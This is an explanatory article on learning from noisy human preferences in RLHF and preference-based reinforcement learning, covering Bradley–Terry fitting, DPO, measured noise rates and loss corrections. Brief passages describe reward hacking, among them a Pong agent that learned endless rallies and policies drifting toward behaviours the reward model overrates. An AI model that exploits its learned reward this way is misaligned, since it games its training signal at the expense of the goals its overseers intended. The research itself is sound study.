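# Learning from noisy human preferences: modelling the noise, regularising against it, and telling signal from error

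## How a learner infers goals from comparisons, and where errors enter

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent or a language model from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a formula that scores what the agent does, and the agent learns by trial and error to earn a high score. For many tasks nobody can write that formula, but people can still tell which of two backflips looks better or which of two answers is more helpful. Preference-based methods collect these choices and infer a score from them. When the learner is a language model, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

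Some of the choices in the training data are bad because people press the wrong button, overlook details, get tired or apply different standards. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some estimate how often the labels are wrong and correct for it, some limit how closely the learner fits them, some drop or reverse the suspect ones, and some keep the disagreement as information about people. The case for each approach depends on how a wrong label affects the learner.

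### From choices to a policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for learning from comparisons with deep neural networks. An agent acts in a simulated environment, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. The system discards the pair if the person declines. A neural network, the reward model, learns to score behaviour so that the chosen clips tend to score higher. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing what to do, towards a higher predicted score. These processes run at the same time, and the changed policy supplies new clips to compare. With 700 choices from a person, the system came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on most of eight simulated robotics tasks.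 With 900 choices, given in under an hour, it taught a hopping robot to do backflips. When the method is applied to a language model, the person compares two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips.

Getting from choices to scores requires an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking from paired comparisons and close kin to the Elo ratings of chess. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two behaviours, then

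P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The choice probability depends only on the reward gap, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. People choose A 50% of the time when the gap is zero, 90% when it is 2.20, and 99% when it is 4.60. Inverting the formula gives the reward gap for a choice probability p as the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)).

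Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable. For each preference label the learner pays a cross-entropy loss of

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

which is small when the chosen behaviour already scores well above the rejected one and large when the scores run the other way. This amounts to logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, and the same text advises treating Bradley–Terry as an approximation to a more complex feedback process.

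The policy then trains on the fitted reward, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard objective for language models as expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

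Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses that known form to skip the separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the starting model's probability for the answer, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so that term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The resulting difference goes into the cross-entropy loss, and the language model trains on the labels in one stage, with its own probabilities acting as the reward. DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption and is still exposed to wrong labels.

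### Four sources of imperfect labels

Close calls are the mildest source of error because the Bradley–Terry model already accounts for them. People's choices should split nearly evenly between two answers of nearly equal quality, and a choice of the slightly worse one is evidence to the learner that the gap is small. Such choices can be very common. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model in place of human judgement and drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry formula. By chance alone, 33.6% of the labels differed from those they would have got by always choosing the higher-scoring answer.

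Uniform noise, by contrast, affects easy pairs as much as hard ones. A slip of the finger is as likely to reverse an obvious choice as a close one. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since in their view some human error remains however large the difference between clips. A random answer is right half the time, so this corresponds to a 5% flip rate. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which simulates errors in graded labels, lists fatigue, misunderstanding and inattention as likely causes of arbitrary answers.

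Which comparisons are mislabelled can matter more than how many. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, trained a simulated lunar lander directly from comparisons, with about a quarter of the labels flipped. Flips concentrated on near-ties lowered the final score only from 262 to 258, while flips spread evenly across all pairs lowered it to 70. Clear comparisons keep almost their full weight when the flips fall on near-ties, but lose half of it when the flips are uniform. A version of the algorithm that subtracted the outcome predictable from the two starting situations still scored 259 under the same uniform flips.

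Content-dependent noise arises when something about the pair makes people err. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe two clips that look alike, and two that differ in a small but important detail, a barely visible football. Labellers tend to get both pairs wrong more often than an average pair. Li and colleagues replace the single flip rate with a function of the two clips, and the noise is uniform when that function is constant. Polished text can also mislead labellers, who may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Because such errors follow a pattern, a network can learn them.

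The last source of error is differences between people. One labeller may consistently prefer brevity and another detail. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that the Bradley–Terry formula cannot distinguish such differences from chance. The formula holds if each labeller always follows a fixed personal bias and those biases have a particular bell-shaped distribution across the population. It also holds if everyone shares the same scores but each judgement is partly random. So if 90% of judgements favour one answer, one person in ten may always disagree, or everyone may choose the other answer one time in ten. Some researchers deny that the person who always disagrees has made an error.

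Simulations often mix several of these. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for simulated robotics, uses a scripted teacher with one setting for how sharply it distinguishes clips of similar quality, one for the flip rate ε, and one for short-sightedness, which gives the end of a clip more weight than the beginning. The teacher first draws a choice from the Bradley–Terry formula, then reverses it with probability ε.

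### What uniform flips do to one pair

Suppose that people who pay attention choose answer A over answer B 90% of the time, and that 20% of all labels then flip at random. The dataset can show A as the winner in two ways: A won and the label survived, or B won and the label flipped. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write this as (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which here gives

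0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05. A reward model that fits the records perfectly will still score A above B, with less than half the true gap. Pairs with other true preferences shrink by different amounts:

| True preference for A | Recorded preference at a 20% flip rate | True reward gap | Gap that fits the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
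| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

When 20% of labels are flipped at random, no recorded preference can exceed 80%, so the clearest preferences are weakened most. Labellers who find options hard to tell apart produce a different pattern. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) models them with a Bradley–Terry "temperature" and notes that doubling it halves every reward gap and turns a 90% preference into 75%, which is almost the same as the effect of the flips. But a 99% preference falls only to about 91% when the temperature doubles, compared with 79% under the flips.

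A learner can still recover the correct ranking of answers when labels are flipped at any rate below one half, and training a good policy depends mostly on that ranking. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that a reward which ranks every answer correctly yields a policy better than the starting model, even if the differences between its scores are all wrong. They also prove that the usual losses recover the correct ranking, given unlimited data, coverage of every pair, and a reward function that attains the lowest possible loss.

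The last condition is restrictive when labels flip. Suppose A leads B by 2.20 and B leads C by 2.20, so that A leads C by 4.39. After 20% of the labels flip, the gaps implied by the records are 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34. No three scores can produce all of these, because the first two gaps add up to 2.10 rather than 1.34, so the fitted scores can only approximate them. They keep the correct order if every pair appears equally often, but can put two nearly equal answers in the wrong order if the labels are concentrated on a few pairs.

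With unlimited and evenly spread data, uniform flips shrink the gaps between rewards but don't change their order. The shrinkage still affects the policy, because the policy step uses the size of the gap. At β = 1, the true gap would multiply the policy's odds of giving A rather than B by 9, while the fitted gap multiplies them by about 2.8.

Content-dependent noise can make the worse option win most comparisons. If A is better because of a detail that labellers usually miss, and their labels on this pair flip 60% of the time, A wins only 42% of the comparisons in the dataset. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only make the learner more confident in the wrong ranking.

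### Why real learners do worse

Labels are limited, and most pairs get just one. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot ranking that used more than 1.7 million comparisons to rank 130 models, over 26,000 for each model. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in a single comparison, so N answers come with N/2 labels, while estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N comparisons. The reward model therefore has to generalise from similar answers. For the 90% pair, a single label favours the worse answer 26% of the time, up from 10% without the flips.

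Flips also make each label weaker evidence. Yu shows that uniform flips scale the average training signal by 1 − 2ε but leave the randomness of each label as large as before. Chowdhury and colleagues find a matching factor in their error bound for a version of DPO that is given the flip rate and corrects for it. The bound grows as 1/(1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so keeping the same guarantee takes about 2.8 times as many labels at a 20% flip rate as with no flips, and 25 times as many at 40%.

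The cross-entropy loss makes wrong labels more harmful, because it sets no limit on the penalty when a label contradicts a confident prediction. If a reward model already has the correct gap of 2.20, a label that agrees with it adds 0.11 to the loss, and a label that contradicts it adds 2.30. Each label also pulls on the scores in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.1 for the label that agrees and 0.9 for the one that contradicts. A wrong label on a pair that the model has right therefore has nine times the influence of a correct one. In the example, the gap settles at 1.05 because the 74% of labels that agree, each pulling with strength 0.26, balance the 26% that contradict, each pulling with strength 0.74.

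That balance needs many labels on the same pair, or on pairs that the network has to treat alike. If a pair has only one label and the network is large enough to handle it separately, no opposing label limits the gap. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens in the recorded direction, even if the label is wrong. Memorisation tends to happen late in training. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a robotics method that screens out suspect labels, relies on earlier findings that deep networks learn general patterns before they fit the noise.

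An experiment by Nishimori and colleagues shows how far practice can fall short of the theory. They built preference pairs from images of handwritten digits, with the digit as the true reward, and trained a network for a hundred passes over 10,000 pairs. With the ordinary logistic loss, the network picked the larger digit in 89.8% of new pairs when no labels were flipped, 73.9% at a 20% flip rate and 58.3% at 40%, even though most labels were still correct at every rate. A loss with a capped penalty reached 86.8% at the 20% rate, so the information was still in the data, and much of the drop in accuracy came from how the logistic loss fitted it.

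Training the policy then turns scattered errors into systematic ones. A noisy reward model overrates some behaviours and underrates others, and a policy trained to maximise the learned score will drift towards the overrated ones. This can happen even with perfect labels. Christiano and colleagues ran a test on the video game Pong with labels taken from the true game score. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies. The reward model's training data had not included the behaviour that the policy later discovered.

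Adding more labels improves the policy only slowly. Aouad and colleagues find that the true reward a policy can gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, which limits how far the policy may move from its starting point. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. A policy that moves further than its data can support risks losing true reward while its score under the learned reward still rises. The same pattern held when the labels had Bradley–Terry noise, though the fit was slightly looser. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels need larger numbers before the pattern shows clearly.

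When labelling continues during training, the damage can also compound, because the policy produces the pairs that people judge next. Lee and colleagues observe that an untrained agent moves at random, so a teacher can convey little by choosing between two of its clips. Many robotics systems therefore let the agent explore without labels first. Cheng and colleagues found that noisy labels can undo the benefit of this exploration. A reward model trained on them distorts the agent's estimates of future reward, which then move the policy away from what it had learned.

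Yu had the same problem when a language model was the judge. The task was to land the simulated lander on the left half of the pad. Early in training, nearly every pair compared two crashes, and when the crashes were similarly severe, the judge was right 53% of the time, close to chance. With the first written descriptions, which left out speed and leg contact, every run crashed in every episode. With fuller descriptions, all five runs learned to favour the left side, but only 27% of episodes ended in a landing, against 92% with error-free labels. This was a small pilot on one task, but it fits Yu's finding that errors on near-ties did little harm. In that test, the useful information came from the clear comparisons, and a policy that always crashes produces very few of them.

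## How noisy human preferences are and how much damage they do

Preference labels usually have no ground truth to check against, so researchers can't count the wrong ones directly. They compare the labels with a reference they trust more, such as an expert, a second annotator, a reward model or a programmed reward, and report how often the two disagree. Published rates range from under 2% to 60%, and much of that variation comes from the choice of reference.

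### Estimates for language-model data

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected noise rates from earlier work, most of them between 20% and 40%. They give 19–37% for people judging chatbot answers to MT-Bench, a set of test questions. Those numbers come from Zheng and colleagues (2023), who measured how often two human judges disagreed about the same pair of answers. The 37% figure also counts votes for a tie.

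The rate at which two people disagree overstates each person's error rate. If each errs independently at rate e, they disagree only when exactly one of them errs, which has probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 19% then corresponds to an error rate of about 11%.

The same list gives noise rates of 21–37% for labels produced by reward models. These labels are usually checked against human choices, so when a person gets a pair wrong and the reward model gets it right, the model's label is counted as noise.

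Estimates of noise vary even for a single dataset. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies in a conversation. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites earlier work that put the dataset's noise at 25–30%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 39%, and at 48% for SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments.

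Pan and colleagues made their estimates with Cleanlab, an open-source program that searches for implausible labels. Cleanlab normally trains a classifier on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest, so it never checks a label with a classifier trained on that label. It flags an example when the classifier gives a different label a higher probability than it typically gives that label on examples that carry it. The estimated noise rate is the fraction of examples flagged.

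| Dataset | What the annotator provided | Examples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity rating of one answer | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness rating of one answer | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Overall rating of one answer, by an AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Choice between two answers | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | Choice between two comments, from votes | 355,456 | 47.8% |

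The rates are low for all the datasets with ratings of single answers and high for those with comparisons. This difference probably reflects the method more than the annotators. HH-RLHF has about 161,000 training pairs, half the number of examples in the table, and Pan and colleagues train their reward model on one answer at a time, so Cleanlab seems to have examined single answers marked as chosen or rejected. A good answer can be rejected because the other one was better. Nobody could reliably predict the mark without seeing both answers, so many of the flagged labels may be correct.

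Cleanlab can also miss errors. Its classifier learns from the same labels it is used to check, so if people consistently prefer confident wrong answers, the classifier will learn to predict that preference. The 39% is the share of labels that are hard to predict, and the true error rate could be well below it.

### When labels contradict the task more often than not

Robotics researchers usually check human labels against the reward function a programmer wrote for the task. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for Adroit, a simulated robot hand that must turn a pen to a target orientation. The labels contradicted the task reward in 60% of pairs from a dataset of human demonstrations, and in 55% of pairs from a dataset that also includes recordings of a policy imitating those demonstrations.

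Random flips alone can't explain rates like these. A labeller who ignored the clips and tossed a coin would contradict the reward half the time, and one who paid attention but made occasional mistakes would do so less often. Luck can push a small sample past 50%. With 100 coin-toss labels, there is about an 18% chance of 55 or more contradictions and about a 3% chance of 60 or more. With 1,000 labels, a rate of 55% or 60% would be very unlikely by chance.

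A more natural explanation is that the labellers used a different criterion from the reward function. The reward adds up a score for every moment of a clip, whereas a person might look mainly at where the pen ends up or how smoothly the hand moves. Yang and colleagues instead call the labels exceptionally noisy and blame their quality for limiting the agents' performance.

The agents' scores don't settle the matter. If the labels had simply reversed the task, an agent that learned from them should have done badly. The method proposed by Yang and colleagues scored 70 on the first dataset and 89 on the second, and an older method, DPPO, scored 76 and 75. But the proposed method also trained the agent to imitate the recorded behaviour on these tasks, which includes competent demonstrations, so imitation could account for much of its score even if the labels were wrong. Training the same agent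 on reversed or random labels would help show whether its score came from the labels or from imitation.

### Scripted teachers and real crowds

Most robotics experiments compute preferences from the task reward instead of collecting human labels. Such perfect labels make a test too easy, so the B-Pref benchmark by Lee and colleagues simulates five imperfect teachers. The stochastic teacher errs mostly when two clips are close in quality, the mistaken teacher flips every label with the same probability, and the myopic teacher undervalues a clip that starts well and ends badly. The skipping teacher gives no label when both clips are poor, and the equal teacher declares a tie when the clips are of similar quality, so neither reverses a preference. Lee and colleagues found that the mistaken teacher did the serious harm, and that reversing 10% of labels could badly degrade the agents they trained.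 For text, Gao and colleagues consider the myopic, skipping and equal teachers unrealistic, since readers don't usually judge an answer by its last lines and annotators often can't declare a tie.

These teachers are only useful if they resemble people. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared an error-free scripted teacher with a human crowd on three tasks for a simulated two-legged walker: standing, walking and running. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. Training used 100 labels from each of ten rounds, spread over the first 190,000 steps. The policies then trained for another 310,000 steps without new labels.

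In the first round, crowd labels produced better policies than scripted labels. Both kinds of teacher labelled the same clips of mostly random movement, and Metcalf and colleagues trained a policy on each set of labels for 20,000 steps. On the walking task, the policy trained on crowd labels earned 87% of the reward of an agent trained on the true reward function, compared with 69% for the policy trained on scripted labels. Crowd labels also led to higher rewards on standing (66% against 54%) and running (101% against 96%).

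Over the full experiment the two kinds of label gave nearly equal results until the last round, after which the scripted labels pulled ahead. From that point to the end of training, the averages were:

| Task | Crowd labels | Scripted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stand | 61% | 96% |
| Walk | 80% | 91% |
| Run | 53% | 60% |

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difficulty of the comparisons. As the policy approaches the target behaviour, the clips in a pair look more alike, so people find it harder to say which is better. A program can still add up the rewards and detect a tiny difference. The reward model learned from the crowd's preferences then generalises poorly to behaviour close to the target.

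The crowd may also have understood the task differently. The "walk" that a policy learned from human labels was a run, with both feet leaving the ground. Agreement between crowd and script was also a poor guide to performance, since policies could perform similarly even when the labels often differed.

A scripted teacher with a fixed flip rate doesn't reproduce this change over time. Human labels were more useful than perfect scripted ones at the start and less useful at the end, so early in training they may be easier to learn from than the 10% uniform flips a method was tuned to handle, and later they may be harder. The stochastic teacher comes closer to reproducing the change because it makes more errors as the clips become more alike.

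### How the damage grows

Researchers can measure how damage changes as noise rises by corrupting labels on purpose. *Beyond Binary Preferences* did this with a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The training labels came from HelpSteer2, where people rate preferences on a seven-point scale from "much worse" through "equal" to "much better". The paper replaced a share of these labels with random points on the scale, then tested the model on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which measure how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

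A random replacement lands on the wrong side of the scale only three times in seven, so the share of reversed preferences is much lower than the share of replaced labels:

| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

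In the last row, another 14% of labels become ties and the remaining 43% are right by luck, so the labels contain no information and the model scores near chance. Scores decline gradually up to that point, and with three-quarters of the labels replaced, the model still keeps more than half of its advantage over guessing on both benchmarks.

Small differences in the table may mean little. The same experiment also moved labels up or down by a single point, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses it. RewardBench scores then ranged from 80.8% to 84.6% with no clear trend, and the highest score came when every label had moved. The four-point drop at 25% replacement is barely outside that range. All these results come from one loss function, designed for graded labels, so they don't show how an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model would perform.

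A 10% error rate could do serious harm in B-Pref, but its setup differs from that of the benchmarks, which test only the ranking of prepared answers. A B-Pref agent trains against its reward model, and its behaviour supplies the next clips to label, so early errors can compound. Agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings avoid that loop. Yang and colleagues trained such agents on simulated walking and running tasks, after first learning a general representation of the environment without labels. Performance declined only gradually up to a 20% flip rate, the highest in that test. When they raised the rate towards 50% on the four-legged robot tasks, the scores fell and their method lost most of its lead over DPPO.

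Im and Li offer a theory of why damage can stay small for so long, covering DPO and several related methods. In their setup, each prompt has two possible answers, one of them correct, and the language model represents the prompt as a point on a high-dimensional sphere. Prompts with the same correct answer cluster around the same direction, which gives two clusters. The model generalises well only if training places a boundary between them.

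Early in training, updates move the boundary based on the difference between the average positions of the two labelled groups. Flipping labels uniformly at rate ε multiplies this difference by 1 − 2ε, the same factor Yu found, but leaves its direction unchanged on average. The boundary therefore stays in roughly the right place until the difference is about as small as the random scatter in a limited set of examples.

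In Im and Li's theorem, the error on new pairs stays close to zero as long as

ε ≤ 1/2 − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N),

where N is the number of labels, γ measures how tightly the points cluster, and C is a constant. The clusters must also be far enough apart. More labels or tighter clusters raise the flip rate that training can tolerate. For loose clusters, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), apart from logarithmic factors. The dependence on ε is the one that Chowdhury and colleagues found for corrected DPO, and halving γ multiplies the requirement by four. Close to ε = 1/2 the protection is gone, and the error rises roughly in a straight line towards 50%.

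Im and Li tested the prediction by training Llama-3.1-8B to recognise statements that express particular attitudes, with up to half the labels flipped. Statements about trading with agents one cannot communicate with were well separated inside the model. Statements about removing safety precautions were less separated, and accuracy on them dropped at a lower flip rate. A smaller Llama model separated both sets less well and was less robust to flipped labels, while a version already trained to follow instructions separated them better and was more robust.

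The theorem describes training that stops early, and these models made only two passes over the data. A 20% flip rate cut accuracy sharply in the digit experiment by Nishimori and colleagues, where the network made a hundred passes. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast would make sense if much of the harm comes from memorising wrong labels late in training.

Im and Li expect the result to extend to flip rates that vary from pair to pair, with ε as the average. That is plausible when the model learns the same distinction from every pair. But real datasets involve many distinctions, and even when the average flip rate is 20%, the labels for one kind of pair can be wrong 60% of the time. The damage may also speed up before the flip rate reaches one half, as Gao and colleagues observed when they trained language models on noisy preferences.

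### When more labels average the noise away

The simplest way to average out errors is to ask several people about the same pair. If each person errs independently 30% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 22% of the time, a majority of 11 about 8% of the time, and a majority of 51 about 0.1% of the time. If each person errs 60% of the time, voting raises the error rate to 65% with three people, 75% with 11, and 93% with 51. More labels help only when the better option wins most of the individual judgements and people's errors are largely independent.

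Repeating labels is expensive, so most datasets rely on overlap between pairs. The scaling study by Aouad and colleagues includes a proof of how this can work. Suppose every pair of m answers is compared once, which requires m(m − 1)/2 labels, and each answer is scored by its share of wins. With 300,000 labels, this covers about 775 answers, each compared 774 times, so chance shifts an answer's share of wins by only about two percentage points even though every label is noisy. As m grows, the answer with the highest share of wins becomes, on average, almost as good as the true best.

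According to the proof, the achievable reward grows with the number of labels at the same slow rate with or without noise. But the guaranteed reward includes a constant that depends on the amount of noise, so noise can still lower the reward at every dataset size.

Their experiments had much less overlap. Each answer appeared in only one pair, so the averaging had to come from the reward model treating similar answers alike. The predicted curve still described the results well with 33.6% of the labels flipped at random. It accounted for 95% of the variation across dataset sizes for the smallest reward model and 96% for a model about three times as large, down from 99% for both without noise.

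Those percentages measure how well the curve fits, not how much the noise reduced reward. The noise was also mild, since it was concentrated on close calls and independent from one label to the next. Each reward model trained for only one pass over the data, which left little opportunity to memorise individual labels. Reversing a third of labels uniformly would remove far more information, and a shared bias towards confident or polished answers would not average out.

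The crowd labels collected by Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people do share errors, or at least standards. Each pair received 50 votes, so independent mistakes should almost vanish from the majority label, yet the policies trained on the crowd's labels still fell behind at the end. Training only on pairs where the voters strongly agreed made no meaningful difference. Some of the gap may come from near-ties, where even 50 votes can split almost evenly. The rest would have to come from something many voters had in common, such as missing the same small differences or picturing the task differently from the programmer who wrote the reward.

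## The case for modelling the noise explicitly

If a formula can describe how labels flip, the inference should include it. In the earlier example, randomly flipping 20% of the labels turned a 90% preference for A over B into a recorded 74%. If the learner knows the flip rate, it can recover the 90% with simple algebra. Otherwise it treats 74% as the real preference, and more labels only make that wrong estimate more precise.

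On this view, ignoring the noise means assuming that the flip rate is zero. That assumption distorts every nonzero reward gap, and by different proportions. No single constant can correct them all, so neither rescaling the fitted rewards nor changing β in policy training undoes the error.

The argument is stronger for preferences than for ordinary classification. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) studied image and review-sentiment classifiers. They note that under uniform label flips, a large enough network with enough data shouldn't need correction, because the most common recorded class is still the right one. They expected correction to help only because real datasets are limited. A policy, however, depends on how strongly one answer is preferred to another as well as on which is preferred, so a preference learner has something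 to correct even with unlimited data.

### Putting the flips into the likelihood

Let h be the reward gap between the recorded choice and the rejected option, and let p = σ(h) be the probability that the model gives to that choice before any flips. Flips change that probability to (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), and the corrected loss is the negative natural logarithm of that:

−ln[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)] = −ln[ε + (1 − 2ε)p].

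Patrini and colleagues call this a forward correction, because it applies the noise to the model's prediction before comparing the prediction with the label.

With many labels on a pair, a cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted share of wins equals the recorded share, q. The corrected loss is therefore lowest when ε + (1 − 2ε)p = q, which gives

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

In the example, the true preference is (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9. The same formula recovers the true preference on every other pair. Uniform flips had left A, B and C with three gaps that no set of scores could reproduce. The correction returns the gaps to 2.20, 2.20 and 4.39, and the first two again sum to the third, up to rounding.

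The correction also limits the damage from a label that contradicts a confident model. The ordinary loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, whereas the corrected loss can't exceed −ln ε, or 1.61 at a 20% flip rate. Each label's pull on the reward gap becomes

(1 − p) × (1 − 2ε)p / [ε + (1 − 2ε)p].

The first factor is the ordinary pull. A 20% flip rate is equivalent to 40% of labels being coin tosses, so the second factor is the probability that the label is a genuine answer rather than a coin toss. If the model has the correct gap of 2.20, that probability is 73% for a label that agrees with the model and 23% for one that contradicts it. The pulls are then 0.07 and 0.21, so a contradicting label has about three times the influence of an agreeing one, compared with nine times under the ordinary loss.

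At a 20% flip rate, the pull is strongest when the model gives the recorded choice a probability of one-third, and it weakens as that probability falls. At a probability of 1%, the pull is 0.03, compared with 0.99 under the ordinary loss. This protects a correct model from wrong labels, but if a reward model makes a confident mistake early in training, the mistake can persist because the correction also weakens the pull of the correct labels that would fix it.

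Christiano and colleagues built a correction of this kind into their system in 2017. They assumed that 10% of answers were random, a figure they set by hand. This amounts to ε = 0.05, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95% and caps the loss at 3.0.

An incorrect flip rate leads to an incorrect preference, and guessing too high is worse than guessing too low. These are the results for the pair with a recorded share of 74%, where the true flip rate is 20%:

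| Assumed flip rate | Corrected preference for A | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 15% | 84% | 1.68 |
| 20% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 98% | 3.89 |
| 26% or more | 100% | grows without limit |

Assuming a flip rate of 10% still improves on no correction. But assuming a rate of 26% attributes every vote for B to flips, so the data put no upper limit on the estimated gap between A and B. The correction therefore depends on how accurate the assumed rate is, and it may not be possible to know the true rate.

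### An unbiased loss

Chowdhury and colleagues take another route in robust DPO, their corrected version of DPO. They leave the model's prediction alone and change the loss so that the effect of the flips cancels on average. Let ℓ(h) = −ln σ(h) be the ordinary loss on the recorded choice, and ℓ(−h) the loss the opposite choice would have given. Their loss is

L(h) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(h) − εℓ(−h)] / (1 − 2ε).

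To see that it is unbiased, suppose that the label before any flip had reward gap h. It survives with probability 1 − ε and contributes L(h), or it flips with probability ε and contributes L(−h). On average the contribution is

(1 − ε)L(h) + εL(−h) = {[(1 − ε)² − ε²]ℓ(h) + [ε(1 − ε) − ε(1 − ε)]ℓ(−h)} / (1 − 2ε).

The second bracket is zero. The first equals 1 − 2ε, which cancels the denominator and leaves ℓ(h), the ordinary loss on the clean label.

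At a 20% flip rate, the corrected loss is four-thirds of the ordinary loss minus one-third of the loss for the opposite choice. Suppose the labeller chose A and the model scores A 2.20 higher than the alternative. The corrected loss is −0.627 if the label is left intact and 3.035 if it is flipped. The average is 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105, the same as the ordinary loss without noise.

The recorded 74% turns back into 90% in the same way. Averaged over all recorded labels, the loss for choosing A has weight 0.74 × 4/3 − 0.26 × 1/3 = 0.9, and the loss for choosing B has weight 0.26 × 4/3 − 0.74 × 1/3 = 0.1. On average, this is the same as training on clean labels of which 90% favour A, so the best gap is 2.20.

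This is the preference version of what Patrini and colleagues call a backward correction, since it undoes the noise instead of simulating it. Its guarantee is stronger than that of the likelihood correction, because its average loss equals the noise-free loss for every reward gap, while the likelihood correction is only guaranteed to have its minimum in the right place. Chowdhury and colleagues apply the same algebra beyond DPO, to separate reward models, squared and hinge losses, and rankings of more than two answers. In the image and text experiments by Patrini and colleagues, however, the forward (likelihood) correction did better despite its weaker guarantee.

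Neither correction can restore the information lost to flipped labels. Dividing by 1 − 2ε restores the average signal but also magnifies the randomness. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that, for the same guarantee, robust DPO on noisy labels needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as ordinary DPO on clean ones. That is 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

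These multiples compare worst-case guarantees for a simplified language model whose log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features. The guarantees also require the starting model to produce answers that cover those features well. For full neural networks, part of the error bound doesn't shrink with more labels.

Noise can also increase the number of labels needed by more when the preference is clear. With n labels per pair, the corrected estimate of p has variance q(1 − q) / [n(1 − 2ε)²], compared with p(1 − p)/n for clean labels. Near a tie, a 20% flip rate raises the number of labels needed by the same factor of 2.8. For the 90% pair the factor is 5.9, because the flips also make a fairly predictable label much less predictable.

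### Why the correction needs restraint

The unbiased loss has a defect that is easier to see after rewriting it. Since ℓ(−h) = ℓ(h) + h, it simplifies to

L(h) = ℓ(h) − εh / (1 − 2ε).

At a 20% flip rate, this loss is the ordinary loss minus a third of the reward gap. As the gap grows, the ordinary loss approaches zero but the subtracted term keeps increasing, so the total has no lower bound. For a single pair, the total is about −3.3 at a gap of 10 and −33 at a gap of 100.

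Chowdhury and colleagues describe the same property in terms of the gradient weight on each label. This weight is the ordinary DPO weight plus ε/(1 − 2ε), a constant that is 0.33 at a 20% flip rate and 2 at 40%. The ordinary weight shrinks as the model comes to agree with the label, but the constant remains. Wrong labels get the extra weight too. The updates go in the right direction on average because correct labels outnumber wrong ones, but this averaging helps little when a pair has only one label and the network can fit that pair separately.

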